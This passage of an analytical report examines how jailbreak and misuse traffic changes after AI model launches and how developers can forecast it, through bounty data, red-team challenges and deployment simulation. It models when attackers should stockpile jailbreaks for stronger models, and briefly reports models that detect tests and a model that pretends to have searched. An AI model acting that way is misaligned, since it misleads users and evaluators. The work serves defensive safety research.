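With a seven-day period before cutoff, an organization that started sending high-risk requests on release day could continue through launch week and lose access the week after. Adversarial traffic would then drop in week two even if nobody had lost interest.

Some banned users also come back. OpenAI warns developers that its blocks work only if blocked users can't open new accounts. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people each start 20 adversarial sessions a week. The developer bans 400 of them, and 150 of those return under new accounts. The weekly count falls from 20,000 sessions to 15,000, although all 1,000 people would continue if they could. The 150 also look like new users with clean records, so a developer that sorts users by account age will overestimate how much new users probe the model. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the same problem with web users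 who clear their cookies during an experiment.

A decline caused by bans lasts only as long as the enforcement does. If the developer relaxes its thresholds, or somebody finds a cheap way to open accounts in bulk, the adversarial traffic could return within days. One way to check whether enforcement caused a decline is to look at accounts that the developer has never warned or banned. If their adversarial sessions hold steady while the total drops, enforcement is the likely cause. If theirs drop too, people may be losing interest, or hearing about the warnings may be scaring them off. The number of bans isn't enough to identify the cause, because it also depends on how hard the developer looks for violations.

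### Easy finds come first

The first people to attack a model will probably find its most obvious weaknesses, and once the developer fixes those, the rest should take longer to find. The closest measurements come from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. In 77% of new programs run by HackerOne, hackers report the first valid flaw within 24 hours, according to the company's 2019 figures in FutureCIO's *Bug bounty programs are on the rise*.

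*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public HackerOne bug bounty programs from December 2013 to February 2016. Bug discoveries peaked within weeks of a program's launch, and most occurred during this initial peak. Afterward, the discovery rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/t<sup>0.4</sup>, where t is the time since launch.

By this formula, the rate declines slowly. In week 26 it would still be 47% of the rate in week 4, and in week 52 it would be 36%. A security team would therefore still have plenty of work after a busy first month. Some programs didn't follow this curve. Twitter's finds came in at an almost constant rate, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after its launch.

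Part of the decline comes from researchers leaving, and Maillart and colleagues offer an economic reason for it. They define a researcher's expected payoff as

U<sub>k</sub> = P<sub>k</sub> × R<sub>k</sub>

where P<sub>k</sub> is the chance of getting as far as a k-th bug and R<sub>k</sub> is the total reward by then. Within a single program, the chance falls as k<sup>−1.85</sup> and the reward grows as k<sup>1.40</sup>. The payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as k<sup>−0.45</sup>. When a researcher hunts across all the programs, the chance falls only as k<sup>−1.05</sup> and the reward grows as k<sup>1.24</sup>, so the payoff rises slowly, as k<sup>0.19</sup>. It therefore pays to take a few bugs from one program and move on to the next.

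The monthly figures suggest that researchers move to new programs when they open. For each new program that opened in a given month, existing programs received about 1.2 fewer reports each, although older programs lost less than younger ones. If jailbreakers behave similarly, a model's adversarial traffic could drop because a rival has released something new, even if the model's own safeguards have not improved. Higher rewards can also attract skilled people late in a program's life. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that after Google raised its rewards, top researchers who were new to its program joined.

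Bug hunters are an imperfect stand-in for jailbreakers. A bug bounty normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, but thousands of people can share a jailbreak until the developer blocks it, so new jailbreaks could become rarer even as more people use existing ones. Later bugs also earned higher rewards on average, so a falling number of finds doesn't mean the remaining bugs are minor. Maillart and colleagues had no data on the hours people spent searching. If finds per hour stayed constant, the total fell because people searched less, not because the easy bugs were running out.

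### Lower count, lower share or fewer reports

Adversarial use falls when the people responsible for it get bored, lose their accounts or leave for a newer model. Growth in ordinary use doesn't reduce the amount of adversarial use, only its share of total use. Some of that growth may come from what Sadeghi and colleagues call a primacy effect, in which people use a product more as they get used to it.

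| Change after launch | Adversarial count | Adversarial share | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users lose interest | Falls | Usually falls | Usually fall |
| Developer bans repeat offenders | Falls, at least until they return | Usually falls | May fall |
| Attackers leave for newer models | Falls | Usually falls | Usually fall |
| Developer patches jailbreaks | May rise or fall | May rise or fall | Usually fall, because fewer attempts succeed |
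| Ordinary use grows | No change | Falls | No change |
| Press and public lose interest | No change | No change | Fall |

Several of these changes usually happen at once, and public reports can then make the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose that over six months boredom and bans halve the number of adversarial attempts, patches halve the success rate, and the chance that a success becomes public falls from 10% to 4%. Successful attacks would fall by 75%, but published incidents would fall by 90%. Harm might have fallen by much less than either figure, because the people who gave up first may have been those who never intended any harm.

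## Why launch week can understate later risk

Some serious attackers may not have started by the end of launch week. A jailbreak against a well-defended model can take thousands of hours to find, and an attacker who already has one may save it for a more capable model. Others may start on the first day and go unnoticed for months, so launch week looks quieter than it was.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

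*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, gives a simple mathematical model of when an attacker should use a new jailbreak. Waiting is risky because the developer may improve its safeguards, or somebody else may find the same jailbreak and report it. But AI models keep getting more capable, so an attacker will be able to do more with a jailbreak that still works next year. In the post's example, an attacker who could make $100 today by having an AI model exploit software flaws could make $200 once model capabilities have doubled.

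Suppose the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. Suppose also that its value grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes T months. If using it today is worth 1 unit, the expected value of waiting d months is

U(d) = 2<sup>−d/h</sup> × (1 + d/T)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. To find the best wait, we need the point where U stops rising. Its slope is

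U′(d) = 2<sup>−d/h</sup> × [1/T − (ln 2 / h) × (1 + d/T)]

Inside the brackets, 1/T is the rate at which waiting adds value, and the rest is the rate at which waiting loses it. The two are equal when 1 + d/T = h / (T ln 2), so the best wait is

d* = h / ln 2 − T

U rises until d* and falls afterward, so the attacker should use the jailbreak at once if d* is negative. With this kind of decay, the jailbreak's average lifetime is h / ln 2, so the best delay is the average lifetime minus one doubling time.

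The post uses 4.3 months for T. METR, a group that tests AI models, currently finds that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly that often. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives an upper estimate of about eight months per doubling for cybersecurity tasks. The table applies the formula to both doubling times.

| Half-life h | Best wait if T = 4.3 months | Chance the jailbreak still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now | Best wait if T = 8 months |
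|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | No real gain | None |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times | 0.7 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times | 9.3 months |

The answer depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured for jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. The public jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tracked are a rough guide at best, because a jailbreak can circulate after it has stopped working, and a secret one may last much longer than one on Reddit. The large families of public jailbreaks circulated for an average of 208 days (6.8 months), which would justify waiting about two and a half months. The small families averaged 42 days, which would justify no wait.

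The gain from waiting is also smaller than the length of the wait suggests. With a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits the full 4.4 months gains about 22% on average and has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A scammer who needs money soon would probably take it now. Attackers also face risks unrelated to the jailbreak, such as arrest or a falling-out with partners. If those risks alone would end half of such plans every six months, the effective half-life drops from six months to three, and the best wait drops to about a day.

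### Would attackers really wait?

A model doesn't usually become much more capable between its launch and its sixth month, although the formula assumes that capability rises smoothly. The big gains come when the developer releases a new model. An attacker therefore has little reason to save a jailbreak for five months to use on the same model. If the post is right, saved jailbreaks should appear after a stronger model is released, possibly on its first day. A quiet launch would then understate the risk from the next model more than the risk from the current one. This distinction may matter little to the many developers who will be running the next model by month six.

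The assumption that value grows by one unit per doubling also matters a lot. If value instead doubled along with capability, the expected value would be 2<sup>d/T − d/h</sup>. This rises forever if h is longer than T, so the attacker would never use the jailbreak, and falls from the start if h is shorter, so the attacker would use it immediately. If value stopped growing after one doubling, nobody should wait longer than T. The post's author acknowledges that value could grow faster or slower than assumed.

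A new model may suddenly be much more useful to some attackers than earlier ones were. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model the company has put in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Earlier models may have been nearly useless to a group that needed this ability. However, OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, so a saved jailbreak might not have been enough to gain access to those functions.

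The post also assumes that attackers plan ahead. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile unknown software flaws, but gives no direct evidence. The Discord users in Shen and colleagues' data who kept a jailbreak off public sites for months are a small example of secrecy, but they wanted it to keep working while they used it, and weren't saving it for later.

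The formula leaves out continued quiet use. It assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak only once and that the jailbreak decays at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Someone who can use a jailbreak discreetly today and again next year doesn't have to choose between using it now and saving it. Saving it makes sense only if using it would noticeably raise the chance of a patch.

Risk can rise later even if no attacker is this patient. According to the post, many people with the skills to attack AI models may not bother yet because the models are too weak to help them. They may start looking for jailbreaks once a model becomes useful enough, and they may be much better at it than the hobbyists whose attempts the developer has been studying.

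Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts in the conversations they studied were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, and they suggest that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated such attempts can become. That inference is fair for the people in their data, but it is weak evidence about hidden or future attackers, who by definition aren't in it. Human ingenuity may also no longer be the limit, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

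### Whether old jailbreaks work on new models

Saving a jailbreak for a future model helps an attacker only if it works on that model. 0DIN, a company-run bug bounty for AI systems, tries all the known jailbreaks in its catalog on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline before 0DIN had finished testing it, so 11 is a minimum.

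If the catalog stayed the same, about 70% as many jailbreaks worked after the first change of model as before it, but only 12% as many worked after the second as after the first. The number would halve after about two releases at the first rate and after a third of a release at the second. If a new model came out every two months, the half-life would be nearly four months at the first rate, which would justify a short wait, and under three weeks at the second, which would justify none. These conversions are very rough. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog or show that the 91 were all among the 130, and 0DIN sells a product for finding jailbreaks, so it has an interest in finding some.

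Cataloged jailbreaks are also the most likely to get fixed. OpenAI tests its new models to make sure they still resist every jailbreak found in earlier testing. On the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retesting reduces how long known jailbreaks keep working but doesn't directly address secret ones, though general improvements in training may break those by accident.

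In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how much chance affects which jailbreaks work on a model. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then train it further, including to refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues started with 75 small pretrained models, built from 25 collections of text with three random starting points each. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They then sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 answers to each prompt and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

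Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same text, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the text also differed. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared only the pretraining text.

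An attacker who relies on a single jailbreak may find that it fails on the next model, especially if the developer has pretrained that model from scratch. An attacker with a large collection is much more likely to have one that still works. When Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model, those prompts worked only about 7% less often on a model from a separate pretraining run. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and they all learned to refuse from the same safety data. A commercial model's successor usually has new safety training and often new safety classifiers, so jailbreaks probably transfer less well between commercial models than they did in this study.

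Greater capability alone doesn't seem to protect a model from attacks. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. An attacker who saves a jailbreak for later may therefore find that it no longer works if the developer puts enough effort into safeguards before the next release.

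Even testing an old jailbreak on a new model can be misleading. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each prompt and found that, for nearly one prompt in five, at least one answer got the lowest possible score and another got the highest. A developer that tries a jailbreak once and sees a refusal may wrongly conclude that it no longer works, when an attacker could succeed within ten tries.

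### How long the search takes

Finding a jailbreak against a strong defense can take attackers longer than a launch week. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its new safety classifiers. To win, participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did so on the last two days, and one of them had found what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

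If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported that hundreds of people had attacked the system and none had beaten it. Participants beat it in the next two days. The timing may be partly due to the prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that Anthropic added on February 5, which may have drawn more effort into the second half of the week.

An earlier trial lasted longer and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a stricter prototype, with up to $15,000 on offer for such a jailbreak. This is too little evidence to conclude that the prototype was much stronger. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average and every hour has the same chance of success, 3,000 hours of searching will find none about 44% of the time.

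The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the defenses.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long expert testers took to break the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

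The time a jailbreak takes also varies with the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives an example in which a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. So a developer that sees no successful biology jailbreaks in launch week shouldn't assume that its defenses against other harms, such as fraud, are holding equally well.

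The seven hours is how long skilled testers took to break one system, while the 3,700 hours is the combined effort that a crowd of very mixed ability spent on another. If seven hours is typical for a professional, a well-funded group could find a way to break a new system on launch day. Less skilled attackers would need far longer, and a system that has improved since 2025 might take everyone longer to break.

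More recently, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models under identical test conditions. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak. The cost differed by more than a hundredfold across the four. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the tests covered 1,000 random combinations of known tricks and 500 chosen with expert guidance. When a model resisted them all, its cost estimate is a statistical lower bound, so the real cost could be much higher. Zero successes in 1,000 independent random attempts would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

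A cost of $14,000 would stop most hobbyists, but it is a small sum for a state or a successful criminal group. The people who could afford to keep searching after launch week may therefore be more dangerous than those who stop.

A model can look safe in its first week because jailbreaks take time to find. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, and people spend 1,000 hours searching in launch week and 300 hours in each of the next 25 weeks. The chance that somebody finds one is 24% in launch week and 90% by the end of six months, even though weekly effort has fallen by 70%. If the model took only seven hours to break, somebody would almost certainly succeed on the first day.

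### The honeymoon effect in software

Security researchers have noticed a similar quiet period in ordinary software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) used up to a decade of records on security flaws in several versions of popular programs. They measured the time from a version's release to its first publicly disclosed flaw, then tracked disclosures up to the fourth. A version had a "honeymoon" if the first flaw took longer to appear than the ones after it. For example, the first might take 120 days and the next three might take 40 days each.

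The effect is odd, because the first flaws should be the easiest to find and a mature program should have fewer left. Yet *Blood in the Water*, by Clark, Blaze and Smith, describes it as occurring in virtually every kind of widely used software. The 2010 study by Clark and colleagues found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. Their main explanation is that attackers need time to become familiar with a new program. They also found that reused code contributed heavily to the discovery of flaws, because attackers may have studied it for years.

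This measure records when somebody disclosed a flaw, so it would miss an attacker who found one on the second day and kept quiet. Attackers may have found flaws during some honeymoons without the public knowing.

Bug bounties show the opposite pattern, with discoveries peaking within weeks of a program's launch. The two findings may be compatible, since a company can open a bounty on a system that attackers already know well, and it pays people to look. An AI launch has features of both, because the model is new but the chat interface is familiar, and people arrive with tricks that worked on the previous model. Hall's 11 working jailbreaks on Fable 5's first day are the equivalent of flaws in reused code, and attacks like these have no honeymoon period.

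A honeymoon period, with few successful attacks at first, is more plausible when attackers are unfamiliar with the defense. Anthropic's public challenge looks a bit like this, since the first complete success took more than five days and three more followed within about two. But participants were working through eight questions in order, so several who started together might also have finished together. The prizes and the approaching deadline could also have caused the successes to cluster. Four successes in one week aren't enough to establish a pattern.

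The same reasoning applies to new kinds of product. An agent that can send email and spend money gives attackers more to learn than a slightly better chatbot does, so attacks in its first weeks may be a worse guide to attacks in its sixth month. On the other hand, attackers don't have to wait for an AI model to become popular, as they might with a new operating system that has few users to target, because the model is as capable on its first day as it will be when millions of people use it.

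A developer could look for a honeymoon by recording when each independent universal jailbreak first appears after a release. If the gaps between jailbreaks get shorter while search effort stays level or falls, attackers are probably learning. If the gaps get shorter only when a bounty opens or the press takes an interest, increased search effort would be a simpler explanation.

### Late adoption or late detection

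The time between a model's release and the discovery of serious misuse has two parts:

time to discovery = time until attackers start using the model + time until somebody notices

If the first part is long, there really was little adversarial use in launch week, but if the second part is long, there was more than the developer's launch figures show.

Company threat reports rarely distinguish slow adoption of a new model from slow detection of its misuse. Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted up to August 2026 includes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos model. If that model was Fable 5, the case came to light within three months of release. Criminals might be slow to adopt the newest model, but the report would also omit any operation that moved to Fable 5 in June and went unnoticed until September.

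Any report that closes soon after a release will be biased toward undercounting misuse, because developers take time to discover it. Suppose 20 criminal groups switch to a new model on its first day, and the developer needs between four and eight months to discover each one. A report covering the first three months would include none of them, and readers might conclude that criminals weren't interested in the model. A report covering the first year would include all 20.

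At least one kind of misuse can move to a new model almost immediately, as MiniMax's distillation traffic did. MiniMax already had the accounts and software in place, and anyone copying a model wants the best one available. The influence operation that used ChatGPT to format worksheets and polish reports had no such reason to hurry, because an older model could do that work. Adoption is probably fastest where the new model offers something attackers badly want and they can easily switch their existing tools to it.

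The start of misuse that nobody noticed at the time is harder to date. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic reviewed recent usage after Fable 5's launch and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This offers some reassurance about obvious failures but is weaker evidence about patient attackers, because Anthropic could find only what its methods could detect, and it had been using them on this model for only days.

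A developer can distinguish late detection from late adoption by going back to its logs. When it bans an account in month six, it can trace when that account first used the model for harm. It can also run its latest safety classifiers on stored conversations from launch week. If they flag many conversations that the old classifiers missed, and human reviewers confirm the harm, detection was late and the launch count was too low. If the new classifiers also find little harm in the launch conversations, and the harmful accounts first appear months later, attackers probably did adopt the model late. Even then, the developer should check for shared payment details or near-identical prompts, in case some of the new accounts belong to people it has already banned.

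## Choosing evaluation samples before release

A developer has no traffic from a model it hasn't released, so it must test the model on other inputs. A collection of attacks shows how the model fails when attacked but not how often it will fail in use. A random sample of past conversations contains attacks in roughly their real proportion, but that proportion may be far too low for launch week, and people aimed those attacks at an older model.

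### Replaying old conversations on a new model

OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest, including the old model's reply.
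2. The new model generates its own reply to each message.
3. Automated tools search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that the developer wasn't yet tracking.
4. Another AI model grades each reply against fixed instructions for each type of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for that type.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

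Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 types of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were dishonesty, such as lying about tools. They fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

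OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

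Deployment simulation was better than OpenAI's existing test at predicting whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common. The existing test was a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%), and the existing test did so for 7 (54%).

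That gap is a little misleading. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism, where every model had an unsafe rate of zero on the challenging prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older test scores 7 out of 10. Simulation still looks better, and it can detect changes that a saturated test can't, but ten cases is a small sample.

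Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Simulation gave the closer estimate for 11 of the 20 types, but by their main statistical measure it was no better overall. Among the 11 types whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was closer for 8. So the method is most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the last one, though the developer can't know in advance whether it will.

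Replayed conversations also look more natural to the model than traditional evaluations do. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or real use, it labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and nearly all traditional evaluations as tests. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Successful requests for weapons instructions could easily be rarer than that, and one success might matter more than thousands of rude replies.

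### Whether the forecasts cover launch week

The GPT-5.4 results provide almost no evidence about launch week. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against conversations from days 7 to 21 after release, when replayed traffic was more likely to resemble the new model's actual traffic than in the first week.

Their windows for the three earlier models do start at release, but they pooled each model's conversations, so they don't report a separate error for the first week. That week was a quarter of GPT-5.1's window but only about 7% of GPT-5's.

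One test measured how much changes in user traffic affected the GPT-5.4 forecasts. GPT-5.4 generated replies to old conversations with GPT-5.2 and to its own later conversations. The model and test setup were the same, so any difference came from the conversations. With a perfectly realistic setup, the forecasts would still have been off by a factor of up to about 2.5.

Most of the large errors came from the simulation setup. Even on conversations from its own deployment, GPT-5.4 sometimes behaved quite differently in the simulation than it had with real users. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's. They have since fixed that difference.

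This is encouraging, but the factor of 2.5 isn't a limit on how much launch week can differ, because the later conversations came from the same two-week window. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

The forecasts were too low for 8 of the 11 types of disallowed content. Harassment occurred at a rate of 63.4 cases per 100,000 replies against a forecast of 36.5, hate at 39.0 against 25.1, and extremism at 4.6 against 1.3. Either users deliberately provoking a new model or an unrealistic setup could produce this pattern. A developer could investigate by also replaying launch-week conversations and checking whether the gap grows.

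Misbehavior also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long windows and concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Sampling the most recent conversations before a release is sensible for forecasting steady use, but it could be a bad way to forecast launch week. Those conversations come from the end of the old model's run, when curiosity about it has probably faded. To preview launch week, a developer could instead replay conversations from the previous model's launch week, if it still has them. The preview would be rough, since the previous launch may have attracted much more or less attention than the next one will.

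### What old traffic can't contain

Old conversations can't include people who arrive because of the new model, such as skilled attackers who had no use for its predecessor.

People who already use the product will also change what they write. In a replay, the user's last message is fixed, and it may respond to something the old model wrote. Suppose someone asked for malware, got a refusal and then rephrased the request to get around the old model's objection. The new model might have objected to something else, and the user would have tried a different approach. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns, but they were estimating rates across all traffic, and persistent attackers may make up too little of it to affect the average.

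An experiment with image generators suggests how much a replay can miss. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture, using at least ten prompts each. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had, and the DALL-E 3 users produced closer copies. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 gave only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

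Participants adapted within a single sitting of at most 25 minutes. The 49% probably doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because copying a picture is a different task from attacking a safeguard. But attackers have at least as much reason to adapt as participants hoping for an $8 bonus, and many of them have much more time.

Forecasts get worse as evaluation samples age. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts were worst where current use differed most from those conversations.

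The sample also leaves out many places where adversarial users might be. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and API traffic. They also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. Someone planning a crime may well have turned that setting off, and an automated distillation campaign would probably use the API.

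This gap is even bigger in OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for which the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that internal and external use differ, so these counts don't directly measure safety with the public. Employees doing their jobs are a particularly poor substitute for people trying to misuse the model. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The realism that Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for newer models.

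### Sampling adversarial conversations separately

A random sample also contains very few attacks. Suppose that a model fails in 2% of adversarial sessions and 0.001% of ordinary ones. If s is the adversarial share, the overall failure rate is

r = s × f<sub>A</sub> + (1 − s) × f<sub>O</sub>

where f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>O</sub> are the failure rates in adversarial and ordinary sessions. With an adversarial share of 0.2%, there are about 5 failures per 100,000 sessions. With a share of 1%, there are about 21. The model is equally safe in both cases, but its failure rate has quadrupled because more people are attacking it.

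At the lower share of 0.2%, a simple random sample of 100,000 sessions would contain only 200 adversarial ones. The developer would expect four failures among them but could easily see two or seven.

The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the developer sorts past sessions into adversarial and ordinary groups, tests a large sample from each, and combines the two failure rates using the formula. The formula corrects for testing far more attacks than a random sample would contain. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this method as future work for deployment simulation.

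The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is the square root of

s² × f<sub>A</sub>(1 − f<sub>A</sub>) / n<sub>A</sub> + (1 − s)² × f<sub>O</sub>(1 − f<sub>O</sub>) / n<sub>O</sub>

where n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>O</sub> are the numbers of sessions tested in each group. The table compares a plain sample of 100,000 sessions with a stratified one of the same size, using the same invented failure rates.

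| Adversarial share | Failures per 100,000 sessions | Standard error, plain sample | Standard error, 10,000 adversarial and 90,000 ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 21 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Stratifying halves the error at the lower share without any extra testing. Most of the remaining error comes from the ordinary sessions, where the developer would expect only about one failure in 90,000, so adding more attacks would barely reduce it.

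The bigger advantage is that the developer can change the mix of adversarial and ordinary sessions without running the tests again. If it expects an adversarial share of 1% in launch week and 0.2% later, it can put both values into the formula. The method needs a lot of old traffic, though, because at a share of 0.2%, it takes about 5 million sessions to find 10,000 adversarial ones.

#### Sorting errors

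A safety classifier would have to do most of that sorting, and its mistakes can badly distort the calculation. Suppose it catches 90% of adversarial sessions and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. At an adversarial share of 0.2%, it would flag 1,178 of every 100,000 sessions, and only 180 of those would be adversarial. The failure rate among flagged sessions would be about 0.3% instead of 2%.

This does no harm as long as the mix stays the same, because the developer can weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their sizes and still get 5 failures per 100,000. But in a launch week with a share of 1%, the classifier would flag 1.89% of sessions. If the developer gave the flagged group that weight and kept the old failure rates, it would forecast about 7 failures per 100,000 instead of the correct 21.

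The forecast is too low because nearly half of flagged sessions would be adversarial in launch week, up from 15%. To avoid this mistake, the developer needs the failure rate among sessions that are truly adversarial. It can have people review a sample of flagged sessions, along with some unflagged ones to estimate how many attacks the classifier misses.

#### Attacks with no known weight

Reweighting corrects the share of attacks in the sample but doesn't improve the attacks themselves. If they all come from old logs, the developer will measure how the new model handles attacks on the old one. The GPT-3.5 tests showed that old jailbreaks can stop working while reworded ones still succeed, so the adversarial sample should include new attacks from people or automated tools that can try the unreleased model and respond to its answers.

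Nobody knows how often real users will try these new attacks, so there is no natural way to weight them in an evaluation sample. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its challenging prompts, and describes the error rates on them as "not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues tried to convert such scores into real-world rates by fitting a line to results from three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, this method forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, while deployment simulation forecast 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4.

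A developer that doesn't know how many adversarial users will adopt new attacks can report the failure rate on those attacks separately, then show what the overall rate would be if, say, a tenth or half of those users adopted them. It shouldn't invent a precise weight for the new attacks, because that would hide the uncertainty.

### Prompts that fail only occasionally

Testing each attack once can also miss failures, because a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then answer it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without jailbreaks. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

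Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the alteration. Each harmful answer x counts as

p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the chance that the original model would produce that answer and q(x) is the chance that the altered one would. The estimated failure rate is the total of these weights divided by the number of answers generated. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

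The method matched the results of plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could measure failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has and most outside testers don't.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a prompt's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A developer may therefore learn more from testing many versions of each attack roughly than from testing one version very precisely.

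### From small tests to large deployments

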